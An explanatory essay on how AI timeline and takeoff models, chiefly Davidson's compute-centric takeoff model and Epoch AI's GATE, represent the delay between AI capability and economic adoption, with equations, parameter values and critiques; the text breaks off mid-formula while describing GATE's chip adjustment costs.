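# How quantitative AI timeline and takeoff models represent adoption and deployment lags

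## Where a delay can enter a forecast of AI's impact

The two main kinds of quantitative AI forecast are timeline models, which estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability or influence, and takeoff models, which estimate how quickly they will go from one such level to a much higher one. Both use measurable inputs, such as the computing power used in training, spending on chips and wages for different kinds of work. Many of these forecasts are about "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The deployment lag is the time between when an AI system becomes able to do some work and when the economy looks different because of it. Every model either gives this lag a value or leaves it out, which amounts to setting it to zero.

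Four types of models treat the lag differently. Compute-centric takeoff models, the best known of which is Tom Davidson's, forecast AI's abilities from computing power and leave out the lag. Integrated growth models, such as GATE from the research group Epoch AI, use slow investment as a proxy for slow adoption. Macroeconomic forecasts take the path of adoption as an input. Scenario forecasts, such as AI 2027, describe a timeline of events in which most of the early developments happen inside AI companies.

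### From a trained system to a change in output

Suppose a company finishes training a system on millions of chest scans, and some months later a research team finds that it spots tumours as accurately as radiologists do. This later date is capability arrival, and it can trail the end of training because somebody has to build a working tool around the model and test it. Before hospitals change how they read scans, a regulator has to approve the tool, technicians have to connect it to the hospital's records, and doctors have to learn when to trust it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for these steps. AI coding assistants spread faster, coming into wide use among programmers within one to four years of release.

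Adoption has no single date, either. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task, which is a type of work such as reviewing a contract, from an instance, which is one contract review. People adopt AI instance by instance, so lawyers review some contracts with it and others without it. Similarly, one hospital may use an AI tool on every chest scan while another has not bought it. An adoption date therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies what share of instances counts as adoption, such as a tenth or half of all scans.

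The last link, from use to output, can add a long delay. Radiologists who read scans faster with AI still have to talk to surgeons and carry out biopsies. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers judged AI's performance on labour-market tasks, cautions that many jobs mix text-based work with physical and interpersonal work that language models do less well. Faster reading also will not increase the number of patients scanned if the department's only scanner already runs all day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mostly by language models and checked by RAND's researchers, cites work on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. It adds that software can spread far faster than electric motors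 did.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell when AI began to raise output. Annual productivity growth has recently risen from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, but AI may not have started the rise. The American think tank EIG (2026) points out that it began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and that it coincided with a pandemic-era burst of new businesses and job changes. AI may well be contributing by now, and this becomes more plausible the longer the rise lasts.

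### Three milestones, one phrase

A forecaster can predict any of three kinds of milestone along this chain. A capability milestone is the date when a system able to do certain work first exists. An adoption milestone is the date when people use such systems on a stated scale. An economic-impact milestone is the date when output, wages or productivity have changed by a stated amount. Sarma and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

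Surveys are a poor guide to the length of the lag between capability and deployment. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But they also list the 69-year gap as an effect of question wording, so it cannot serve as an estimate of the lag.

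People have used "transformative AI" for all three kinds of event. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained her usage in an interview with Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She defined the term by an impact, economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. But her date came from a proxy, the year in which someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would have this effect if copies of it were in use everywhere. She therefore defined the term by an event at the end of the chain but dated one near the beginning. In her written definition, she connects the two by assuming that people use the software wherever it would be profitable. When she told Filan why the true date might fall later than the proxy, she mentioned missing data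 and training environments but not slow adoption by customers.

Economists have used "transformative AI" in other ways. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe asking authors at a 2025 conference to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out the consequences. In that exercise, transformative AI is purely a capability. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues has "transformative effects" by 2030, meaning that AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. This definition combines adoption with impact, but it would still fall short of Cotra's threshold, because an economy growing at 15 percent a year takes about five years to double.

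AI's capabilities and its impact can differ in how fast they grow as well as in when they arrive. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson separates capabilities takeoff, the pace at which AI's abilities grow as they approach and pass the human level, from impact takeoff, the pace at which its effects on the world grow. Abilities might rise quickly while regulation and safety concerns hold back use, and impact takeoff would be slow if those barriers fell only over decades. Impact takeoff could also be faster than capabilities takeoff if more advanced systems need less time to spread, because their effects would then follow sooner after those of earlier systems.

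Studies that measure capability should not be used to date adoption, and the more careful ones make this clear. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* explicitly warns that its results cover what AI can do, not whether deploying it would be worth the cost. The rating scheme in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) scores each task assuming a fully trained worker and no cost, legal or organisational barriers. It treats as separate questions whether the typical employer could justify the expense, comply with the law and supply the necessary data systems.

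### Task-based models and bottlenecks

Most economic models in this field are task-based, meaning they represent the economy as a long list of tasks. People, machines or AI perform each task, and output depends on all the tasks together. Progress in AI moves tasks from people to AI. The modeller has to weight tasks to calculate a share of them, and Davidson weights each task by the total pay people earned for doing it in 2020.

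Let f(t) be the share of tasks that AI can do at time t, and A(t) the share that it actually does. The deployment lag is what keeps A below f. The definition of f may already include some of this lag. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) counts a task as one AI can do only if the necessary workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could make them within a year if they prioritised them. A model with a looser test would have a larger f for the same technology and need a longer lag to reach the same A.

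Davidson's summary contains a simple version of the arithmetic. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People move to the other half, where each task now gets twice as much labour, and if AI at least matches the old output on its own half, total output doubles. Because AI copies are plentiful, output on the automated half can go on rising. But this helps less and less while the human half stands still, in the way that a kitchen with unlimited chopped vegetables and one cook serves only so many dinners. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI on the automated half would add a further factor of four, which makes eight in all. For an automated share x, total output grows by a factor between

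1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ),

where ρ is a negative number that expresses how badly tasks substitute for one another. With Davidson's ρ of −0.5 the upper exponent is 3. Automating 20 percent of tasks then multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating 75 percent multiplies it by 4 to 64.

Tasks that people still have to do are the bottleneck. Davidson admits that the strength of this bottleneck is a guess. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks substitute for one another less easily, equivalent to a ρ of −1. This lowers the exponent in Davidson's formula to 2 and cuts the maximum gain in output with half of all tasks automated from eightfold to fourfold. In the formula, the gain climbs steeply as x, the automated share of tasks, approaches 1, so a delay in automating the last tasks holds back far more output than an equal delay in automating the first ones.

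A lag is a period when firms do not yet use AI on a task it could do, while a bottleneck is another task that can keep the gains small even when firms use AI everywhere they can. Agrawal and colleagues, summarising a chapter by the economist Ben Jones, list physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption together as constraints on innovation. A model should represent these constraints differently, because approval delays the use of a new drug-discovery tool only until it is granted, whereas a six-week cell culture takes six weeks however many laboratories have the tool.

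### Four ways to write a lag

The simplest equation moves the whole capability curve to the right by a fixed number of years, L:

A(t) = f(t − L)

A fixed shift L suits a delay set by a procedure of fixed length, such as a regulator's review or a procurement cycle. The review takes the same time however profitable the product is, so the delay does not respond to incentives unless the modeller changes L by hand. Adoption also proceeds at the same speed as capabilities. If AI's abilities take three years to go from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, adoption also takes three years, but starts later. The equation cannot represent Davidson's case of an impact takeoff that is faster than the capabilities takeoff, because that requires L to shrink.

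Partial adjustment lets adoption chase capability:

dA/dt = (f − A)/τ

Here dA/dt is the yearly change in adoption and τ (tau) is a time constant in years. In each short interval, adopters close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If f jumps and then stays constant, they close about 63 percent of the gap in τ years and 95 percent in 3τ years. The equation represents many firms that switch at different times, as equipment wears out, contracts end and staff retrain. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes the gap between capability and adoption to complements that firms must develop first, namely workflows, skills and organisational practices. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), job boundaries are fixed in the short run, but in the long run the firm redraws them around AI, weighing the lower wages of narrower jobs against the cost of coordinating more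 of them. One can think of τ as the time the firm takes to move from the fixed boundaries to the redrawn ones.

Under partial adjustment, a bigger gap brings more adoption per year, so the delay responds in a limited sense to what AI offers. But the fraction of the gap closed each year stays the same however much the unused opportunity is worth, unless the modeller ties τ to profit. When f rises in a straight line, A eventually trails it by τ years, just as it would under a fixed shift of that length. After a sudden advance, however, a fixed shift produces no adoption for L years and then all of it at once, while partial adjustment produces its fastest adoption immediately.

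Historians of technology more often find a slow start, a rapid middle and a slow finish, and the usual equation for that is the logistic S-curve:

A(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

The midpoint m is the date when adoption reaches 50 percent, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Adoption is 10 percent at t = m − 2.2/k and 90 percent at t = m + 2.2/k, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/k years, or ten years if k is 0.44. Adoption grows in proportion to both the share of firms that have adopted and the share that have not, which fits a process of imitation, where firms copy neighbours who have already made the technology work.

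In this basic form, the S-curve does not depend on f, so adoption can overtake ability. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, prevents this by multiplying the share of tasks AI can do by the fraction of those tasks that firms actually automate. That fraction follows a logistic curve with its own ceiling. At Chen's midpoint values, AI can eventually do 60 percent of tasks and firms automate 80 percent of those, so AI ends up with 48 percent of all tasks, and some tasks it can do are never automated. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) uses a separate logistic curve for each successive wave of the technology, each with its own speed and midpoint. Frank Bass's older diffusion model instead distinguishes adopters who innovate from adopters who imitate.

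An S-curve with fixed k and m depends only on time, so it cannot respond to incentives. This fits poorly with the account in Chen's paper, in which firms speed up adoption when falling demand squeezes their margins. The squeeze does not affect the paper's adoption curve and instead enters as a separate term in the equation for labour's share of income.

The remaining approach derives the delay from a decision. Let K be a firm's stock of AI chips and other equipment, and I the amount it adds in a year. On top of the purchase price the firm pays an adjustment cost, commonly

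(φ/2)(I/K)²K

so that expanding twice as fast costs four times as much extra. The constant φ (phi) measures how severe the penalty is. A firm that maximises profit expands until I/K = (q − 1)/φ, where q is the value of one more installed unit divided by its price. Delay here comes from physical scarcity, of chip factories, power connections or construction crews, and it does respond to incentives: when AI becomes more valuable, q rises and the firm pays to go faster. Korinek and colleagues have a related device in their supply of capital, which is slow to adjust between now and 2030. As a stand-in for adoption in general, the approach has an obvious gap, since a hospital waiting for its regulator gets no earlier answer by paying more for chips.

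The table assigns each model family to the form of delay it mainly relies on. No family relies mainly on partial adjustment, and the closest mechanism is the slow movement of workers between jobs.

| Model family | Form of the lag | Response to incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-centric takeoff models (Davidson) | Fixed shift with L = 0 | None, since there is no lag |
| Integrated growth models (GATE) | Rising cost of fast expansion, plus slow movement of workers | Yes, through investment |
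| Macroeconomic models (Chen; Korinek and colleagues) | Imposed adoption path, a logistic S-curve in Chen | None, unless the modeller changes the path |
| Scenario forecasts (AI 2027) | Dated events in place of an equation, with a shift near zero inside AI companies | As the writers judge |

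## Davidson's takeoff model, which forecasts capability and sets the delay aside

Davidson built his model on Cotra's 2020 forecast, often called Bio Anchors because it draws on comparisons with biological systems such as the human brain. Cotra estimated how many FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) it would have taken to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020 and several years of serious effort. She then projected the money spent on the largest training run, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson explains in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the forecast date is when these three together meet the training requirement. It is therefore the date of affordable training described earlier, and slow adoption afterwards would not move it.

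Davidson's Full Takeoff Model keeps this structure and adds the period before the date, when AI can do some of the work but not all of it. Such systems could speed up the research that leads to their successors. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, describes it as an endogenous growth model, meaning that technical progress comes from research and investment inside the model instead of following a fixed trend.

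### From computing power to automated tasks

The central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Halving the FLOP an algorithm needs for the same result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. For example, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. Because the three factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add.

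Davidson then links effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks AI can do. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train, and AI able to do 20 percent of them would take 10³². This 10,000-fold difference is the effective FLOP gap. "Cognitive" covers anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, including a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. The 20 percent starting point is fairly arbitrary, though a single success such as automated driving could account for all of a 5 percent threshold, and at 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if people used it wherever it was profitable.

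The evidence for the size of the gap is weak, and Davidson allows anything from a factor of about 10 to a factor of about 100 million. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a gap nearer 100, but that comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, while AI may be far better at some tasks than at others.

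Firms have organised most jobs around a person who knows the whole context, so handing a fifth of a job to a machine usually means redesigning the rest, which has typically taken decades. Davidson does not count that fifth as something AI can "readily" do if AI could do it only after a long reorganisation. AI might then pass his test for part of a job only shortly before it could do the whole job. Obstacles to adoption therefore narrow the gap between those two points and make the modelled takeoff faster.

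Between and below these two thresholds, the model fills in a curve on which each tenfold increase in training unlocks more tasks than the last. To count a task as automated, the model also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion a day before email counts as automated. This condition rarely matters because, on Davidson's best guesses, the world could run about ten trillion copies of a human-level system by the time anyone trained the first one.

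### How early AI speeds up later AI

Even without help from AI, effective compute grows because people invest in it. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Each doubling of cumulative software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Both relationships weaken as the technology approaches its physical limits.

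AI then adds to this growth in three ways: it does software research, it does hardware research, and it produces goods and services, which makes the world richer and raises spending on chips. A simplified equation in the *Takeoff speeds report* shows how this works for hardware research:

I = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

I is the total research input, K the physical equipment, L the number of researchers, C the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. The parameter α, set at 0.3, is the share of the work that only equipment can do. When f is zero, research input grows only as fast as the number of researchers and the amount of equipment do. As f rises, growth depends increasingly on C, which grows much faster than the number of researchers.

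If effective compute grows 100 percent a year, AI becomes a bigger source of research growth than additional human effort once f reaches about 25 percent. The crossover for spending on chips comes later, at about 45 percent, because equipment has a larger role in the general economy. Davidson expects somewhat higher thresholds when he includes the bottleneck from tasks AI cannot yet do.

Better software, better chips and more spending then make the next training run larger, and the larger run produces AI that can automate more tasks, which completes the feedback loop. Davidson assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than other tasks, so AI may already do 40 percent of AI research when it can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive work.

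### Where the delay enters

Davidson uses "necessary deployment lag" for the time organisations would need to put AI to work if they made it a priority, and "actual deployment lag" for the time they really take. His test for whether AI can "readily" automate a task limits the necessary lag to one year. When AI can first readily automate 20 percent of tasks, even firms that prioritise deployment may therefore need up to a year to put it to work. The same limit applies at 100 percent, so it does not add a year to the time between the 20 and 100 percent dates.

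Beyond that year, the model contains no deployment lag. AI starts doing a task as soon as it can readily automate it. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* lists factors that could delay deployment in reality, all of which Davidson leaves out of the model, including regulation, resistance from established firms and the minor effort of fitting AI into a workflow.

Davidson also assumes that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. If they took time to retrain, fewer people would be improving AI than in the model, and progress would be slower. He thinks this matters most if early systems take over whole jobs, because a worker who loses only part of a job can carry on with the rest.

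Investment does respond late in Davidson's model. Spending follows its existing trends until "wake-up", the point when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, equivalent to about $3 trillion a year. After that, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by 17 percent a year instead of about 4, and the software research workforce grows by 25 percent instead of 20. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap, while total spending on chips doubles about every three years.

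A capability again triggers this surge, even if nobody has bought anything. Davidson says the money could come from AI companies' revenue or from investors who have seen impressive demonstrations, but he does not model either source in detail. The difference matters because slow adoption would hold back revenue but not demonstrations.

The model includes a delay in hardware research. Developers can run a better algorithm on every existing chip at once, but a better chip design is useless until a factory makes the chips. The model therefore tracks the world's stock of chips separately from each year's production, and users can add a further lag between design and manufacture. Research spending also takes time to have an effect, because progress depends on the cumulative total. If annual hardware research spending suddenly starts growing by 17 percent a year instead of 5, the cumulative total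 takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10 percent a year. These delays slow the creation of more capable AI, but they don't represent the time customers take to start using it.

Leaving out the adoption lag also affects the model's starting point. In 2023, estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Davidson took this as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, since 1 percent would be worth about $500 billion. But sales may also have been low because customers had not yet adopted AI for tasks it could already do. If so, the model's starting estimate of capability is too low.

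### The forecast, and the growth rates that come with it

Davidson accounted for uncertainty about the inputs with a Monte Carlo analysis, running the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn values. He took the training requirements from Bio Anchors and raised them tenfold because doing every cognitive task is harder than being transformative. He also redrew values that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research. This lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000.

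The model's median date at which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors. There is a 10 percent chance that it comes before 2030 and at least a 10 percent chance that it does not come before 2100. The median time for AI to go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent is 2.9 years. For tasks within software and hardware research, the median is 4.3 years, because research is easier to automate and reaches its own 20 percent mark earlier. Abilities rise without sudden jumps in these simulations. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the rise to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

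The same simulations project gross world product. Ten years before full automation becomes possible, the median time for the world economy to double is 21.1 years, close to today's pace. It falls to 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 with two years to go, and 0.7 with one. A doubling in 2.4 years means growth of about 33 percent a year, so explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30 percent a year, begins in the model about two years before AI could do all cognitive work.

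Davidson warns that these growth rates are very probably too high because the model leaves out deployment lags. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, automating 90 percent of tasks in models of this type raises output per person at least tenfold. That is growth of about 1 percent a year if spread over 300 years, but more than 20 percent a year if spread over ten. Growth therefore depends on how fast firms actually automate, which the model assumes is as fast as they could.

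Davidson roughly estimates how long automation would take in practice in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft report. If people succeed in making AI do what they intend, he expects about three years between AI that could automate 20 percent of tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He expects about ten years between its actual use in 20 percent of tasks and its use in more than 95 percent. He expects use to spread more slowly because new technologies usually take decades to affect growth noticeably, workers and organisations facing replacement will try to block AI, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even when the evidence indicates that AI is safe. He is not confident in the ten years, partly because very advanced AI might get past these barriers quickly. If the same gain in output took ten years instead of three,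 the average growth rate would be less than a third as high.

The lag also weakens a test of whether takeoff is slow. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if the world economy completes a four-year doubling before it starts a one-year doubling. This happens in 74 percent of the simulations. A lag could raise that share by spreading growth out, or lower it if barriers held back many uses and then fell at the same time.

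### What happens if nobody uses the AI

Davidson also calculated how long takeoff would last without help from AI. In his simplest version, effective compute grows about threefold a year and crosses a 10,000-fold gap in eight years. He describes this as a world where people use AI only for demonstrations. The full model adds further obstacles to human research and investment, which raises the time to about 12 years. If AI instead helps as soon as it can, takeoff lasts about five years.

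This comparison gives an upper bound on how much slow adoption could lengthen takeoff. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, using no AI at all adds only about seven years. An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* gives a difference of nine years, with takeoff lasting 14.0 years without automation and 5.0 with it. The effect varies a lot with the inputs. In a scenario with low training requirements, takeoff lasts 16.5 years without automation and 3.7 with it. In the conservative version of the main scenario, it lasts 46.5 years without automation and 27.0 with it. Overall, Davidson concludes that automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast.

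This bound still assumes that investment surges after wake-up, so takeoff could last longer than 12 years if unused AI also failed to attract money. The bound also covers only the time AI takes to become fully capable, not the time the economy might take to adopt the finished system.

The run without automation is much too broad to represent an ordinary delay in adoption, because it removes AI from software and hardware research as well as from the rest of the economy. An AI company can still use its own models to write code while a hospital waits three years for regulatory approval. Davidson expects only small lags in AI research and chip production, where adoption does not depend on public acceptance.

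In the simplified equations, if AI has automated 20 percent of tasks everywhere and effective compute is growing at 100 percent a year, AI adds about 10 percentage points to the growth of world output, and the model adds the same amount to growth in chip spending. In software research, AI adds 20 points to the growth of research input, which eventually becomes 25 points of growth in software efficiency. The eventual effect on chips is 70 points, although most of it would arrive too late for a five-year takeoff. On these figures, the general economy contributes the least of the three, so a lag that affected only ordinary customers would probably account for a small part of the seven years.

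Davidson's forecast date is earlier than that of Bio Anchors. He attributes about six years of the difference to partly capable systems helping research and economic growth, and about two years to faster growth in spending on training. The six years depend on people using these systems promptly, mainly in research, so slower adoption would make the forecast date later.

### Davidson's correction for frictions

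Davidson adjusts the simulation results by eye to reach his final view. He lengthens takeoff by roughly 30 percent because the model omits delays in using AI for AI research, delays in moving workers, and the tedious parts of developing AI, such as gathering data. He also adds about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year, mostly because AI's abilities might jump suddenly.

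| Percentile | Simulated takeoff (years) | Davidson's final view (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The median hardly changes because the adjustments nearly offset each other. The 30 percent correction for frictions alone would raise it from 2.9 to about 3.8 years, and the added chance of a sudden jump brings it back to 3. The frictions outweigh the chance of a jump at the slow end, where the 80th percentile rises by about 30 percent and the 90th by 60 percent. The 60 percent rise is larger than the stated correction, so it must reflect further judgement about very slow cases.

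Even the final figures describe when AI could readily do the work. The correction does not cover slow adoption by hospitals, banks or government offices, except insofar as slow adoption affects AI development. It also leaves out unusual efforts to hold AI back, such as a delay of more than six months because of fears of a catastrophe. The three-year median therefore does not estimate how long the economy would take to change, for which Davidson's rough estimate of ten years for actual deployment is the better guide.

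### The case for leaving the delay out

The best argument for Davidson's choice is that capability is easier to forecast than impact. To predict impact, a modeller has to forecast capability and then make assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and integration, each of which adds error. The right assumptions also differ between fields, and a capability forecast lets readers apply a different lag to each one. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that regulation might keep AI out of many goods and services without slowing software research, and that a shortage of equipment might hold back technology without preventing a large military advantage.

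People who judge AI's danger by its economic output or adoption may also notice it too late. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 15 percent chance that AI adds less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before some AI system could disempower humanity. The $3 trillion excludes AI's work on AI research, where a company might concentrate its best systems instead of selling them.

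These are good reasons to forecast what AI will be able to do, but they do not support the model's growth figures, which are forecasts of impact that omit the lag. Davidson also concedes that the share of tasks AI could "readily" automate is hard to observe, and that the concept may reflect the growth model more than reality. Forecasters can check an adoption rate against surveys and sales, which makes errors easier to find.

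### Criticisms that bear on deployment

*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives several reasons to expect longer timelines. One is that firms will often adopt AI that is worse than the people it replaces. An AI system that does 80 percent as much work as an employee at a tenth of the cost is more profitable, but the task's output falls unless the firm runs more AI. The review suggests that where automation doubles output in Davidson's model, it might raise output by only 50 percent in practice, leaving less money for research and chips.

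Davidson treats a task as automatable only if AI can at least match the previous human output on it, and his calculation depends on this condition. Many cheap copies of an AI could meet it where a single copy would not, but a firm that only wanted to cut costs might not run them. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the growth figures, but a weaker reason to doubt the date of full automation. Output affects AI progress mainly through chip spending, and Davidson argues that early AI could raise chip production even if much of the economy changed little.

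The review also says that automated tasks will shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did when machines made food cheap. The model already includes this effect, which produces its bottleneck from the remaining human tasks. The review's objection that displaced workers will cause costly disruption is stronger. Davidson lists their slow movement among his limitations and allows for it in the 30 percent, but he does not estimate its size separately.

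Some sectors might also keep AI out by controlling data. According to the review, powerful professional groups are likely to limit the use of their members' work for training, particularly in health care, which makes up about 18 percent of the American economy. If developers cannot get medical records, AI may never learn certain tasks, and its capability stays lower. A ban on hospitals using the product would delay only adoption. Davidson's model leaves out both problems, but only the lack of data would change the date he forecasts.

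The review also argues that people will stay in control of safety-critical work because language models cannot reason reliably about unfamiliar situations. Its evidence comes from tests of models available by 2023, and later systems are much more capable. Hospitals and airlines might still want people in charge of very capable AI, but that would be a reason to expect slow adoption, not slow progress in AI.

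The review's clearest estimate of a change in timing concerns how much additional researchers speed up progress, not adoption. The review argues that they help less than Davidson assumes, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to happen in sequence. A larger penalty for this moves the most likely date of full automation from 2040 to 2045. Davidson's own analysis ranks this input third in importance for the speed of takeoff, behind the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap.

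The *Takeoff speeds report* discusses another objection, that adoption changes what AI can do. Once a firm has automated invoicing and standardised its records, a weaker system than it would otherwise need can take over payments. The model misses this because a task becomes automatable only when the largest training run is big enough. Davidson accepts the criticism and suggests that a better model would lower the training requirement for further tasks once AI had been able to do neighbouring ones for a few years. He expects this change to make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely, but considers the effect small compared with his uncertainty about the training requirements.

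### Inputs that events have overtaken

Several of Davidson's 2023 inputs are now out of date because spending, AI revenue and training runs have all grown far beyond the levels he started from. He put annual investment in AI hardware and software at tens of billions of dollars and the largest completed training run at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The wake-up threshold has matched events least well. Investment surged while AI revenue was still a small fraction of the threshold of $3 trillion a year, which suggests that investors acted on what they expected AI to do. An earlier wake-up brings forward the date of full automation but could make takeoff slower. Takeoff in the model is fast partly because developers devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run. In 2023 Davidson thought this share could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 it could rise only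 by a further factor of 10 to 100. Any increase that developers make before AI can perform 20 percent of tasks is no longer available to speed up takeoff.

The rule that redraws inputs implying that AI can already do more than 5 percent of research tasks also needs revising, since programmers now use AI widely. Davidson's assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years was cautious even at the time, when most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years.

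The training requirement influences the results more than any other input, but it remains a guess. When Davidson lowered its median from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. That nine-year change is far larger than the effect of his 30 percent correction for frictions, which adds less than a year to the median takeoff.

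## Growth models in which slow investment stands in for slow adoption

Davidson's growth figures are too high partly because his model economy deploys AI so easily. Integrated growth models use a similar account of how AI improves but place it in a fuller model of the economy, where fast expansion costs extra and investors weigh present costs against future gains. The main example here is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025. Most of its frictions, the features that slow growth, act on investment, and none represents customers' delay in adopting tools that already work.

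In GATE, one imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, runs the whole economy. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also divides computing power between training new AI and running existing AI. It chooses these splits to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, discounting later consumption by 5 percent a year. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), presents this as a benchmark for an economy with few market failures. The planner foresees the results of every decision unless the user switches on an option for uncertainty.

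### From chips to output

The first of GATE's three modules turns money into effective compute. As in Davidson's model, better software immediately improves existing chips, while better hardware improves only new ones. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at about 30 percent a year, so the planner has to keep buying them just to maintain its stock.

The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks AI can do. By default, this share starts at 10 percent, begins to rise at about 10^30.5 FLOP, and reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5 FLOP, which is close to Davidson's best guess. Each tenfold increase in compute between those points adds roughly 15 percentage points. Using 100 times more computation to run a model has, by default, the same effect as using ten times more to train it, up to a limit.

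This module also measures AI's work in "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power the planner assigns to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. If matching one person takes 10²⁰ FLOP a year and the planner assigns 10²⁶, the task gains a million digital workers.

The macroeconomic module combines the work done on all tasks with ordinary capital to produce output. Doubling the combined work, with capital unchanged, raises output by about 57 percent. The remaining human tasks act as a bottleneck, with a default ρ of −0.65, which is between Davidson's value and the one Korinek and colleagues use. The planner then reinvests part of the output in chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

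### Why an automatable task has no adoption lag

GATE ranks tasks from easiest to hardest and gives each a position i between 0 and 1. If f(t) is the share AI can do, the work done on a task is

L_i + N_i if i ≤ f(t), and L_i otherwise

where L_i is the number of people on the task and N_i the number of digital workers. A second rule prevents the planner from assigning computing power to tasks beyond f(t). There is no other condition. Once AI can read chest scans, the planner can assign computing power to reading them, and output rises in the same period. No hospital has to buy the tool, and no regulator has to approve it.

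AI may still do less than it could because computing power is scarce. A digital worker needs about a billion times as much computing power for the hardest tasks as for the easiest. Automating a task early also takes more computing power. If the task needs ten times more training than the largest run so far, each digital worker uses 100 times the normal amount. The planner may therefore leave some automatable tasks to people for a while and use the chips where they are worth more. In the model, this gap closes as computing power becomes cheaper, regardless of how long real organisations would take to change how they work.

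A modeller who wanted to add diffusion to GATE could replace f(t) in the rule with a smaller share A(t), the share of tasks for which organisations have adopted AI. The *GATE* paper does not do this, but it mentions that a later version might include regulation that keeps AI out of certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges.

### The cost of expanding quickly

When the planner adds ordinary capital worth I to an existing stock K, the total cost is

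I + aI²/(2K)

The second term is the adjustment cost described earlier, with a in place of φ. By default a is one year. If the existing stock is worth $100 billion, adding $10 billion in a year costs $10.5 billion, adding $20 billion costs $22 billion, and doubling the stock costs $150 billion. The extra cost is small at an ordinary pace, since replacing the 6.5 percent of capital that wears out each year costs about 3 percent more than the normal price.

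The appendix to the *GATE* paper gives a much higher figure for this cost. In its example, one year's spending equals the value of the whole stock, and around 70 percent of that spending is lost to adjustment costs. The equation gives a loss of about 27 percent, so the 70 percent is probably the share left after those costs.

The formula for chips is steeper:

(Q/(χaH)) × [(1 + aIH/Q)^χ − 1]

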